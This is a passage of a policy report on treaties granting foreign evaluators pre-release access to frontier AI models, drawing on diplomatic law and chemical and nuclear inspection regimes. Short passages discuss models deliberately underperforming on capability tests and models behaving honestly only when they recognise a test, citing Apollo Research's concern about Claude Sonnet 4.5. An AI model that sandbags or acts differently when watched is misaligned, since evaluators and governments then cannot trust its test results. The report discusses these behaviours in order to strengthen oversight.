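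| Access to | Charnock and colleagues (3 levels) | Brundage and colleagues (4 levels) | Hurel and colleagues (3 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning record | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| System prompt | Level 1 | Not placed | Level 2 |
| Log-probabilities or similar scores | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Fine-tuning | Level 2 | Above level 1 | Level 2 |
| All internal activations | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
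| Training data | Topics at level 1, detailed breakdown at level 3 | Samples at level 2, all at level 3 | General description at level 2, all at level 3 |
| Time | At least 20 working days, more at level 3 | Weeks, then months, then years | Not covered |

These differences would matter in a contract. Two governments could both promise "level 1 access", yet one evaluator would get the reasoning record and the other would not. If only the reasoning shows that a model is holding back, the two evaluators might reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

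Applying the RUSI matrix to a treaty also requires some care. Google supported the project, and the matrix's ratings are based on expert judgement rather than incident counts. More importantly, the matrix covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. A foreign government's evaluators may pose different risks because their employer also runs intelligence services.

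### One cyber test at two levels

Suppose a requesting state wants to know whether a new model can write a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. Its evaluators have three weeks and the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. They ask a version without safeguards to write the exploit 100 times, read its reasoning and run the code, but every attempt fails.

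If the model never succeeds in testing, it may be unable to do the task, the evaluators may have asked badly or given it poor tools, or it may have been holding back. The reasoning record would help show whether it was holding back if the model wrote down what it was doing. The failure may also be bad luck. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. The evaluators would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success. A criminal with a program that checks each attempt automatically could keep trying until one worked.

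At the middle level, evaluators can also fine-tune the model on examples of similar exploits to see whether a little training is enough for it to succeed. If part of the task has a short, known answer, such as the name of the vulnerable function, they can use log-probabilities to measure how likely the model is to give it. Log-probabilities help less with a complete exploit, since many different programs might work. The evaluators also get a detailed description of how the developer ran its own cyber tests, so they can see whether it used better tools than they did.

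Levels 1 and 2 support different conclusions. In the sample conclusion Brundage and colleagues give for their level 1, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion covers only three weeks of testing, less than the 20 working days in the EU's Code. In their sample for level 2, the auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it had followed its own release procedure. A minister deciding whether hospitals must urgently update their software would want the level 2 conclusion, but may well have only the one from level 1.

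This suggests that states negotiating a treaty should first agree on what an evaluator should be able to conclude, and then list the access needed to reach that conclusion. Hurel and colleagues similarly recommend matching access to the purpose of the evaluation.

### Rules for tests that keep changing

In 1958 critics of a diplomatic convention feared that it would make working customs rigid. With AI models, the greater danger is that a treaty would preserve tests that no longer work. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024. By April 2026 Mythos Preview could finish a simulated attack on a whole network. A treaty drafted in 2024 around apprentice-level tasks would by then have required a test from which governments could learn very little about the strongest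 models.

Another problem, which harder questions may not solve, is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo Research's tests, but Apollo was concerned that this might have been because the model recognised that it was being tested. The answers alone cannot settle this, because a model that is honest only under observation would give the same answers in a test as one that is always honest. Evaluators may be able to tell the two apart if they can see the raw reasoning, the activations or full transcripts of the developer's own tests. If a treaty guaranteed only the right to query models, evaluators might therefore learn less and less from that access as models improve. RUSI likewise expects outside evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated.

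A fixed minimum could even reduce the access evaluators get. Developers usually have no obligation to give evaluators access, but they sometimes do so anyway. Once a treaty defined what they had to provide, a cautious legal department could cite it to refuse newer kinds of access.

But much of what evaluators and developers argue about is procedure rather than test methods: who may request access, how quickly the developer must answer, how long the evaluator gets, and who sees the report first. Brundage and colleagues want access agreements to specify what auditors may examine, how they may use and store the information, and when the developer may restrict or end their access. They also want independent mediation, so that disputes over scope do not delay the audit. States could settle all of these matters in a treaty without specifying any tests.

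The basic vocabulary of access has also lasted better than most cyber tests, though its record is only three years long. Hurel and colleagues report that Bucknall and Trager's 2023 classification included sampling a model's outputs, inspecting the model, fine-tuning it and modifying it. The much longer lists of 2026 still fit mostly under those headings.

A treaty could also require evaluators to say when their findings expire. Companies constantly change the filters, tools and instructions around a model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that evaluators state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A certificate for a particular version with particular safeguards would then lapse if the developer gave the model a new tool, even if nobody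 had yet written a test for that tool.

The methods could go into annexes that a technical committee revises, perhaps every year. The annexes would list accepted tests, minimum times and the access that each type of evaluation requires. This answers the rigidity objection for methods, but it works less well for the depth of access. Replacing one set of cyber tasks with another is a technical matter, but moving from querying a model to inspecting its activations changes what the host state and the developer have to reveal. A host state is unlikely to let a committee decide that by majority vote, and if it insists on a veto, the annex could become as hard to change as the treaty.

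Drafters might avoid this problem by promising, in the main text, whatever access an evaluator needs to reach a stated conclusion, and leaving the details to the annex. That would be more precise than the EU Code's "appropriate access", because the access could be judged against a purpose. Someone would still have to rule on what the evaluator needs when the developer disagrees, probably within days if the model is about to go on sale.

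## Does reciprocity still work when a few countries host the developers?

A ruling on how much access an evaluator needs will have little effect if the host state can ignore it without consequence. The Vienna Convention has a similar weakness, since it has no inspectorate and its drafters moved compulsory dispute settlement into an optional protocol. Governments mostly obey it anyway, because nearly all of them have diplomats abroad whom other governments could mistreat in return. A country that hosts AI developers has much less reason to fear retaliation from countries that host none.

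### How the Convention enforces itself

Embassies exist only by mutual consent, so a state that receives a mission usually sends one too. Denza calls a state's representatives abroad "in a sense hostages", because they may suffer if their own government violates the immunity of foreign diplomats. States can also retaliate over small matters, so a government that is difficult about minor privileges or points of protocol may find its own diplomats treated the same way.

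The *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* also gives the receiving state lawful ways to deal with a mission that misbehaves. Under Article 9, that state can declare a diplomat *persona non grata* at any time, even before the diplomat arrives, without explaining why. The sending state must then recall the diplomat or end the posting. If it does not do so within a reasonable period, the receiving state can stop recognising the person as a member of the mission. The diplomat would then soon lose immunity, which is a strong personal reason to leave, whatever the home government thinks.

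The International Court of Justice (1980) explained in its judgment on the Tehran hostages why a state may expel diplomats without giving reasons. One of a diplomat's functions is to find out, by lawful means, what is going on in the receiving state. The point at which this becomes espionage is hard to define and harder to prove. A government that had to prove its case might have to choose between tolerating a spy and revealing how it caught one.

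Governments don't expel diplomats lightly, largely because the other side can do the same. Retaliation doesn't have to match what provoked it. After someone poisoned the two children of a Libyan dissident in Portsmouth in 1980, a British court imprisoned four Libyans who had no diplomatic status. Libya responded by expelling three British embassy staff from Tripoli, as the Foreign Secretary, Sir Geoffrey Howe, later told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1984).

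Article 47 makes some retaliation lawful. A receiving state may not discriminate between countries, but it may apply a provision restrictively to a country that does the same to its mission there. For example, Article 26 gives diplomats freedom to travel, except in zones closed for national security. If one government closes much of its territory to foreign diplomats, another may restrict that government's diplomats in the same way without restricting other countries' diplomats. Article 47 also lets two countries agree to treat each other better than the Convention requires.

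This applies when a state reads a rule narrowly, not when it breaches one. A state whose diplomats are under arrest may not lawfully arrest the other side's diplomats. Higgins notes that a fundamental breach of a treaty would normally release the injured state from its obligations towards the offender, but thinks this principle does not fit the Convention, which has its own remedy of breaking off relations. Even then, and even in a war, Articles 44 and 45 require each side to help the other's diplomats leave and to protect the empty embassy and its archives. A third country, known as the protecting power, can look after the building and the interests of any citizens who remain.

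The lawful sanctions are therefore fairly mild. For the physical safety of their diplomats, governments also rely on each other's fear of unlawful retaliation.

### The Tehran hostages

On 4 November 1979, militants overran the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Iranian authorities ignored repeated calls for help, and on 17 November Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that most of the hostages would remain under arrest until the United States handed over the former shah for trial and returned his property. Iran's leaders could evidently enforce the rules when they wanted to. Police had protected the embassy from a large crowd three days before the takeover, and on 6 November Khomeini told the militants occupying the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah to leave.

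The United States sued Iran on 29 November, which it could do because both countries had accepted the optional protocols on disputes. Iran took no part in the case. In December the Court ordered it to release the hostages, and the Iranian foreign minister publicly rejected the order the next day. In letters to the Court, he called the hostages "a marginal and secondary aspect" of a larger problem, which he said was 25 years of American interference in Iran, including the CIA's alleged part in the 1953 coup.

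On 24 May 1980, the International Court of Justice held that this would have been no defence even if Iran had proved it. The Court described diplomatic law as "a self-contained régime", which grants privileges and provides the remedies for their abuse. Iran could have expelled any American it suspected of spying, or closed the embassy, but it had declared no member of the embassy's staff *persona non grata*. The judges found by thirteen votes to two that Iran had broken its obligations, and unanimously ordered it to free the hostages at once.

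The Court called the Convention's remedies "entirely efficacious". That was a good answer to Iran's complaint, because Iran could have expelled any diplomats it suspected of spying. The remedies did not help the United States, because expelling Iranian diplomats could not free the hostages. Washington instead acted outside the Convention. It froze $12 billion in Iranian assets and in April 1980 attempted a military rescue in which eight servicemen and a civilian died, according to E-International Relations.

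The judges were still preparing their judgment at the time, and they warned that such an operation could undermine respect for the judicial process. The Court's summary, *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), records a sharper objection from the Soviet judge, Morozov, who wrote in dissent that the United States was acting as judge in its own cause by freezing the assets and planning to use them as its own authorities decided.

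Iran held the hostages for more than a year, until Algeria brokered their release. Denza believes the judgment greatly helped the United States keep international support and eventually secure that release. It is hard to separate the judgment's effect from that of the frozen money, which Iran presumably wanted back. Reciprocity deters a government only if it values its own missions more than what it could gain from a breach, and in 1979 Iran's leaders apparently cared more about the shah's return.

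### The shooting in St James's Square

On 17 April 1984, someone fired from a window of the Libyan mission in London at a protest against Colonel Gaddafi. The shots killed a policewoman, Yvonne Fletcher, and wounded ten demonstrators, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Bureau ready for search*. Police surrounded the building but could not lawfully enter it without Libya's consent, which Libya refused. In Tripoli, hostile crowds gathered at the British embassy and the authorities detained several Britons.

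Britain first proposed ending relations by agreement. Everyone in the Libyan mission would have safe passage out of Britain, British diplomats would leave Libya safely, and Britain could confirm that no weapons remained in the building. Libya refused this too. On 22 April Britain broke off relations and gave the Libyans a week to leave. They left on 27 April, the same day British staff left Tripoli. Three days later, British authorities entered the empty building with a Saudi diplomat present and found weapons. Italy became Britain's protecting power in Libya.

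Britain showed more restraint than the law required. Libya had joined the Convention with a reservation that allowed it to ask for a suspect diplomatic bag to be opened or, failing that, sent back. Because Britain had never objected to the reservation, it could have applied the same rule to Libya's bags. Instead, it let them leave without a search or scan, and the Foreign Office's legal adviser confirmed to MPs that the decision was political rather than legal. Higgins remarks that governments can find it convenient to let people think international law left them no choice.

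The British government also let people go who had no immunity. Denis Healey, speaking for the opposition, said there were eleven of them and asked why the police had not first established whether they were involved. The government said it would have had difficulty finding enough evidence to charge them. Healey suspected that it feared reprisals against Britons in Libya, and called that reasoning "an invitation to blackmail".

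Howe estimated that there were up to 10,000 of these Britons in Libya. He argued that the government should break off relations only "in the plainest possible case", because it had to protect British subjects living abroad (Hansard). No British government had previously broken off relations over an abuse of immunity. Higgins concluded that a state's willingness to use its lawful remedies depends largely on whether it thinks its citizens in the other country are at risk, and that no amendment to the treaty could change that. In 1996, twelve years later, ministers were still telling Parliament that without Libya's co-operation "it was not possible to bring charges against any individual" (Hansard).

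After shots from the Libyan embassy in London killed a police officer in 1984, the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee considered whether Britain should try to amend the Vienna Convention. It decided that this was virtually impossible and might not even be desirable, because British diplomats in many countries needed the same immunity. Countries that host AI developers would need a comparable reason to keep a promise of foreign access to their models.

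### An illustrative example

Countries without a frontier developer have little to withhold in return. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that all fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are twenty states and ten developers, seven in state A and three in state B. A state gains 2 points for each foreign developer its evaluators can reach. A host state loses 1 point each time it admits one foreign government to one developer, because every visit takes staff time and may leak secrets.

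In the first case, every state sends its own inspectors to every foreign developer. State A gains 6 from access to the three developers in B but loses 133 by admitting nineteen governments to each of its own seven developers, for a net loss of 127. State B gains 14 and loses 57, for a net loss of 43. Each of the other eighteen states gains 20 from access to all ten developers and loses nothing.

Now suppose the states send one joint team to each developer and share what it finds. The gains stay the same, but A's cost falls to 7 and B's to 3.

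In diplomacy, each of the twenty states sends nineteen missions and receives nineteen. With the same values, each gains 38 and pays 19.

| | State A | State B | Each other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers hosted | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Foreign developers to reach | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Separate inspections | 6 − 133 = −127 | 14 − 57 = −43 | 20 |
| One joint team | 6 − 7 = −1 | 14 − 3 = 11 | 20 |
| Diplomacy | 38 − 19 = 19 | 38 − 19 = 19 | 38 − 19 = 19 |

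The threat of retaliation protects embassies because a state that closes another's embassy saves 1 but loses 2 when the other state responds in kind. With separate AI inspections, A saves 7 by shutting out a state that has no developers, and that state has nothing to close in return. Even B cannot deter A, because if each shuts the other out, A saves 7 and loses only 6.

Separate inspections would still benefit the twenty states as a group. The eighteen states without developers gain 360 between them, while the hosts lose 170. The eighteen could offset the hosts' losses by giving up about 9.4 each and still keep more than half of what they gained, but the inspections themselves don't transfer any of this gain to the hosts. With a joint team, A is only 1 short of breaking even, so a small concession on another issue would be enough.

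Pooling inspections also matters more than the exact values. For A to accept separate inspections without compensation, the benefit of reaching a foreign developer would have to be more than 44 times the burden of admitting one government. With a joint team, it would have to be only about 2.3 times that burden.

The model treats visits by allies and rivals as equally risky, although a host would see a large difference. It assumes that costs simply add up, but one theft of an AI model's weights could outweigh every other cost in the table. It omits the possibility that a joint team might make leaks more likely if twenty governments saw its findings. It also overstates the gains from separate inspections, because the nineteenth inspection of the same AI model would probably find much less than the first. It leaves out what a host learns about flaws in its own developers' AI models, as well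 as the companies' own reasons to welcome or resist inspectors. Finally, it treats access as the only thing these states want from each other, although they also trade, share intelligence and form alliances.

### What the governments say they want

The White House tried to keep new models from AISI in September 2026. Stan reports that it held that it should see American models first, to secure its own systems and because the companies were American. Neither reason justifies excluding allies permanently, and the administration reportedly relented in October.

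The Trump administration is hostile to international rules on AI, but has moved towards more oversight at home. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The same report describes the White House as wary of anything that might make American companies lose ground to Asian competitors. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, after rogue AI agents had breached companies. In October a new presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times.

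In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposed technological monopolies and exclusive groups. Those are complaints about being shut out of other countries' technology. The initiative included no offer to let foreign governments examine unreleased Chinese models.

Britain wants common rules that include access. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN, a few hours after Trump spoke there, that Britain could be an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards", which it would pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. More than twenty countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, have backed a separate initiative led by Norway and Finland. Britain did not sign it. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister who thought Britain should have signed, said the government wanted to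 stay aligned with Washington partly because of Britain's special access to American models through AISI.

If Jones is right, the host state has gained some leverage by favouring one requesting state. Eighteen countries might get better terms by negotiating together, but a country that already has good access risks losing it by joining them. A non-discrimination clause copied from Article 47 would not necessarily prevent such favouritism, because Article 47 allows states to agree on better treatment.

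### Closing the market

Developers want customers in the requesting states. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines a middle power in AI as a place that has no frontier developer but can use its market, regional influence or regulation to influence how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. In principle, such a country could refuse to let a company sell a model there until the country's own evaluators had tested it.

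In September, British officials told AI companies that Britain expected full visibility of new models, and threatened to legislate, but ministers have since backed away. On 5 December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to give independent researchers access before release. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Reynolds feared that if Britain legislated alone, it could be left without the technology it needed to defend itself. Constantin (2026) summarises his argument in a headline: *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

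A threat to close the market works only if the company needs the customers more than they need the model. Reynolds evidently doubted that this was true of Britain. The host state can also threaten to cut off access to the model. *Sovereign by necessity* argues that the June 2026 export controls, and the exemptions that followed, turned access to models into "an instrument of alignment diplomacy". A country that loses access may lack the best models for defence while attackers still have models nearly as good.

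A larger market gives more bargaining power. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, notes that the United States threatened tariffs on countries that kept their digital services taxes. It proposes that willing countries act together, since the EU's size helped it pass its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. The comparison with access is imperfect because a tax takes money from a company, while an inspection may expose secrets that the host state wants to protect. As with the AI Act, market power is also weakest over models that a developer never offers in that market.

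### Offering expertise and warnings

A requesting state can also make its evaluators useful enough that the host wants them. AISI is the strongest candidate. Bloomberg has called it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee hopes Britain can export its skill in testing and use it to influence how AI develops. AISI's budget of £80 million a year is still small compared with the more than £2 trillion that Metreweli said the world spends on AI.

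Expertise is a rather fragile source of leverage. Evaluators stay good by working on the newest models, so if a host cuts off their access, their skills gradually fade and the host loses less by keeping them out. The host can also hire its own evaluators. Most of the countries that want access have no equivalent of AISI to offer.

Evaluators can also warn the host about dangers it has missed. In the example, A would break even if each visit by the joint team gave it information about its own developer worth one-seventh of a point. That seems easy to achieve, given that AISI and CAISI have found flaws that developers fixed before launch. However, the host might learn the same things from its own evaluators.

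Warnings give a host a reason to let evaluators in, but a requesting state can hardly punish a refusal by withholding them. On 30 November Burnham read MPs a letter from AISI, which said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He promised to publish the letter the same day, so American officials could read it without giving anything in return. Britain could keep a future warning to itself, but that would be reckless if a dangerous model could attack British networks too.

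### Withholding chips and machines

A few countries without a leading frontier developer make hardware that the developers cannot easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwanese factories make most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory used with them. The paper on token taxes places the vast majority of the AI supply chain in the United States and China, but a country with a small share can still matter if nobody else makes what it supplies.

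In the example, one such country could offer A far more than the 1 it needs to accept a joint team. But threatening to cut off supplies would be a drastic way to seek three weeks of access to a model. A cutoff would hurt the supplier's own companies first, and would work slowly because existing data centres would keep running. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their security. These countries are more likely to quietly get better terms for themselves than to enforce a treaty for everyone else.

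### The two hosts and each other's models

In the example, only State B has developers that A would want to reach. The United States and China, by contrast, each have reasons to look at the other's models. Each might want to know whether the other is close to a dangerous capability, or whether it is keeping a promise not to build something. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty based on this interest, in which the two countries would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence and each would make its own efforts to verify that the other was complying.

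If A and B exchanged access, A would reach three developers and admit one government to seven, for a net loss of 1, while B would gain 11. A would agree if it valued access to each of B's developers slightly more, as a government that fears its rival's secret projects might. But several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so American evaluators can already test those models without offering anything in return. Only access to unreleased models and internal records would be new, and China would probably guard these most closely. Admitting a rival's evaluators would also be a greater burden than the 1 assumed in the example, since each side would suspect the other of using its visits to copy the technology.

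An exchange between the two hosts could be reciprocal, as diplomacy is, because each side could retaliate by ending the other's visits. The other eighteen states would gain nothing unless the hosts let them see the results. The proposed superintelligence treaty would start with only the United States and China on its governing council, partly because a small group can act faster. It leaves room for other states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands might qualify for a seat on that basis, but Norway probably would not.

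## Can states promise access to private companies and guarded technology?

A host state that wanted to let foreign evaluators in would still have to get them access to a private company. The Vienna Convention is of little help here because it mostly requires governments to restrain their own officials. Its obligations are much weaker when diplomats need someone else's property. Article 21 requires the receiving state to help a mission find premises, in accordance with local law, but not to make a landlord sell.

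An access treaty would have to go further. The host state would break its promise if the developer kept the evaluators out, even though the developer would not be a party to the treaty. Governments have made similar promises in treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear material, under which international inspectors visit private plants, including some in the United States. But those visits depend on a good deal of domestic preparation.

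### From a treaty to a working login

Suppose the United States joined a treaty that gave British evaluators three weeks of access to each new American frontier model before release, and a company in San Francisco had a model almost ready.

Ratifying the treaty would bind the United States internationally, but officials would probably also need a law from Congress before they could compel a company to cooperate. The process can take years. The United States signed its protocol on nuclear inspections in June 1998, but the protocol did not enter into force until January 2009, according to a list published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

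In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. For chemical weapons, Parliament did so in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which gives the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero its inspection powers. Britain has no such law for AI models. It would need one to keep its side of a treaty, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although its parent company is American.

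With a statute in place, an official could order the company to admit the evaluators. The order would have to name the model, the type of access and the dates. The American statute on nuclear inspections, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the US government to give a site's owner or operator written notice before international inspectors make certain visits. The company might still refuse. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that an inspector generally needs a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objects. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that trade secrets can be property, so a government that discloses them may have to pay compensation. A dispute with a developer over either point could easily last longer than three weeks.

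Even if the company agreed to the visit, the Commerce Department could block it. In June 2026, the department cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models. Holding the tests in California might not help, because American export rules generally treat showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. One part of the government could promise access while another refused the licence. The statute would have to exempt treaty visits from licensing or require the department to decide within days.

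Security clearance could take months if the host began vetting evaluators only when a model was ready. The chemical and nuclear treaties avoid this delay by keeping standing lists of inspectors. A member of the chemical treaty has 30 days to reject a proposed inspector and can still object later, but it cannot remove anyone from a team once it has been notified of an inspection. The nuclear protocol gives states three months to reject an inspector and one month to issue a visa.

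The evaluators would also need a secure place to work and enough computing power. A company about to launch a model needs its computers for other work, and could truthfully say that none were free. An inspected state provides chemical inspectors with working space, transport and interpreters, and the inspectors' organisation pays for these. Computing power could cost far more than an interpreter, and an AI treaty would have to settle who pays for it.

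Finally, the company could appeal. It might offer access to the finished product when the evaluators wanted the version without safeguards. If a judge suspended the visit, the model could be on sale before the ruling. A treaty cannot abolish the right to go to court, but it can set deadlines and specify what access the evaluators get until the dispute is settled. The Chemical Weapons Convention does something similar.

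### How inspectors get into a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, and nearly every state has joined it. It also applies to private industry because many of the chemicals used to make these weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks but can also be made into mustard gas. The treaty requires each member to give inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) access to the relevant facilities, pass criminal laws against the banned activities, and set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

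Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies tell their government which listed chemicals they make or use, and the government sends declarations to The Hague. Britain reports on each year within 90 days of its end and must declare its plans for the most dangerous chemicals at least 90 days before the year they cover, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Inspectors then visit some plants to check the declarations. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero tells British companies that most declared industrial sites are eligible for inspection.

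A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the timetable. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. If it objects to the requested boundary, it has 24 hours to propose another. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing. The two sides can then negotiate the boundary for up to 72 hours. If they don't agree, the inspected state's version becomes final, but it must still provide access within the area originally requested. Inspectors therefore get in no later than 108 hours, or four and a half days, after landing.

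The inspectors and the inspected state negotiate what the inspectors may see inside, under a procedure called managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, so that inspectors do not learn a company's recipe. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion.

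The treaty also requires the inspected state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account any constitutional duties it has regarding property rights, searches and seizures. This lets American officials get a warrant without breaching the treaty, but a state may not use the clause to conceal a violation.

The inspectors' immunities come from the Vienna Convention. The general rules in the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* give inspectors the same protection from arrest that diplomats have under Article 29 of the Convention, protection for their quarters and papers under Article 30, and immunity from the courts under Article 31. They also copy the tax exemption in Article 34 and the protection for diplomats in transit in Article 40. Functional necessity is again the basis, since the immunities serve the treaty rather than the inspector's personal benefit. *Los privilegios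 e inmunidades de la Organización*, an article on the OPCW's legal status, found almost no legal conflicts over these immunities.

The 1961 Convention has already served as a model for a treaty that opens private plants, but only for the rules that protect visitors. That treaty's drafters had to write their own rules on access.

Challenge inspections also depend on governments' willingness to accuse each other, and as far as is publicly known, no member has ever requested one. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of allegations of chemical weapons use, but noted that the secretariat cannot start an investigation on its own. An access treaty that worked only through accusations might also go unused. Routine access to every new frontier model would be easier to request, since asking would not imply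 that anyone had cheated.

### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited Iraq's declared facilities every year and missed a large secret weapons programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* recounts. In response, the IAEA's members adopted a model Additional Protocol in 1997, which states can add to their existing inspection agreements. The Protocol gives inspectors the right to visit more places, called complementary access.

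The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons. If inspectors are already at a site, they can ask to see another building there on two hours' notice. They may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and, at some locations, examine records. The IAEA may not use these visits to check a state's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It must usually give the state a chance to explain an inconsistency before it asks to visit.

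A state can also request managed access to protect companies' commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still credibly establish that there is no undeclared activity. A US regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Subsidiary arrangements*, lets a site ask the US government to negotiate special arrangements for it with the IAEA.

The Protocol requires less of states when research is private. A state must declare nuclear fuel research that it funds, authorises or controls, even if the work involves no nuclear material. For private research of the same kind on enrichment, reprocessing or certain types of waste, it must only "make every reasonable effort" to supply the information. Frontier AI research is mostly private, so an access treaty that copied this wording would impose only the weaker duty on most of the research it had to cover.

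According to the IAEA, 191 states had inspection agreements in force by mid-2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported that inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications that year, collected nearly 1,000 samples and checked more than 24,000 seals.

Inspectors used complementary access in 2019 and 2020 to visit three undeclared locations in Iran, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at each. But Iran had signed its Additional Protocol without ratifying it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iran began to apply the Protocol provisionally in 2016 and stopped in February 2021, on its parliament's orders and after almost three years of American sanctions.

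The argument continued in June 2026, when Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to admit inspectors. Two days later, the head of the IAEA insisted that an interim deal with the United States required Iran to admit them (Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). Even where a treaty regulates access in detail, the state that controls the territory can shut inspectors out if it is prepared to accept the consequences.

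Access does not quickly produce certainty either. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. It had not yet reached that conclusion for the other 62.

### Why a model is harder to inspect

A visitor who learned a great deal about a chemical plant would still have to build a factory and buy the ingredients to copy it. Someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, and because the developer's own copy stays where it was, there may be no sign of the theft. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras to detect whether anybody has moved something, and these would not detect the copying of a file.

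Managed access is also harder to apply to AI. A chemical company can cover its computers during an inspection because they usually have nothing to do with the weapons inspectors are looking for. An AI developer could hide its customer list and product plans, but not the model, because the model is both the secret and what the evaluators have come to examine.

Chemical inspectors are not allowed to operate a plant, so they ask the staff to run any process they need to see. A developer's staff could likewise run tests for foreign evaluators, which would keep the evaluators away from the machines. But the evaluators would need some proof that the staff had used the right model and returned all the results.

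| | Chemical challenge inspection | Nuclear complementary access | Pre-release access to an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to answer | Is the state breaking the ban? | Is there undeclared nuclear material or activity? | What can the model do, and how does it behave? |
| Normal trigger | Another member's accusation | A decision by the IAEA | A planned release |
| Main evidence | Chemical samples, buildings, records | Environmental samples, radiation, records | Answers, reasoning, internal workings |
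| Can the site hide its main secret? | Usually | Often | Only in part |
| Can a visitor take away a working copy? | No | No | Yes, with the weights |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* avoids much of this difficulty because its draft agreement would regulate hardware. The draft would prohibit clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside monitored facilities, and would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Inspectors can count chips, which makes chips a closer parallel to nuclear material than models are. But a foreign government could not learn from a chip count whether a new model could break into its hospitals' computer systems.

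The chemical and nuclear treaties also give each member something in return for its openness, because inspections make it less likely that a neighbour has secret weapons. An access treaty that banned nothing would not give a host state that reassurance. Even in the nuclear system, the model Protocol lets nuclear-weapon states accept only the measures they consider useful, while other states with comprehensive agreements must accept them all. The United States might well ask for the same choice over AI.

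### What foreign testers could leak

A host state has good reasons, unrelated to protectionism, to refuse foreign evaluators access. Some of them work for governments that also run spy agencies. If an evaluator stole a frontier model's weights, a rival could use the model without paying the huge cost of training it, and could remove its safeguards. No court could order the rival to return the copy. Even an honest evaluator might expose the weights by being careless with a password.

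Evaluators can also reveal secrets from memory. After three weeks inside a developer's systems, an evaluator may remember how the developer trained the model or which approaches failed, and might later take a job with a competitor. A promise of secrecy is hard to enforce when the person who breaks it lives in another country.

Evaluators who test a model's hacking skills may also obtain working attacks on software that hospitals and power companies use everywhere. Their government might report the flaws that these attacks exploit so that someone can repair them, or it might keep a few secret for its own spies to use. The American and British governments both have formal procedures for making that choice. The tests themselves can go wrong too, as one of AISI's cyber tests did in the summer of 2026.

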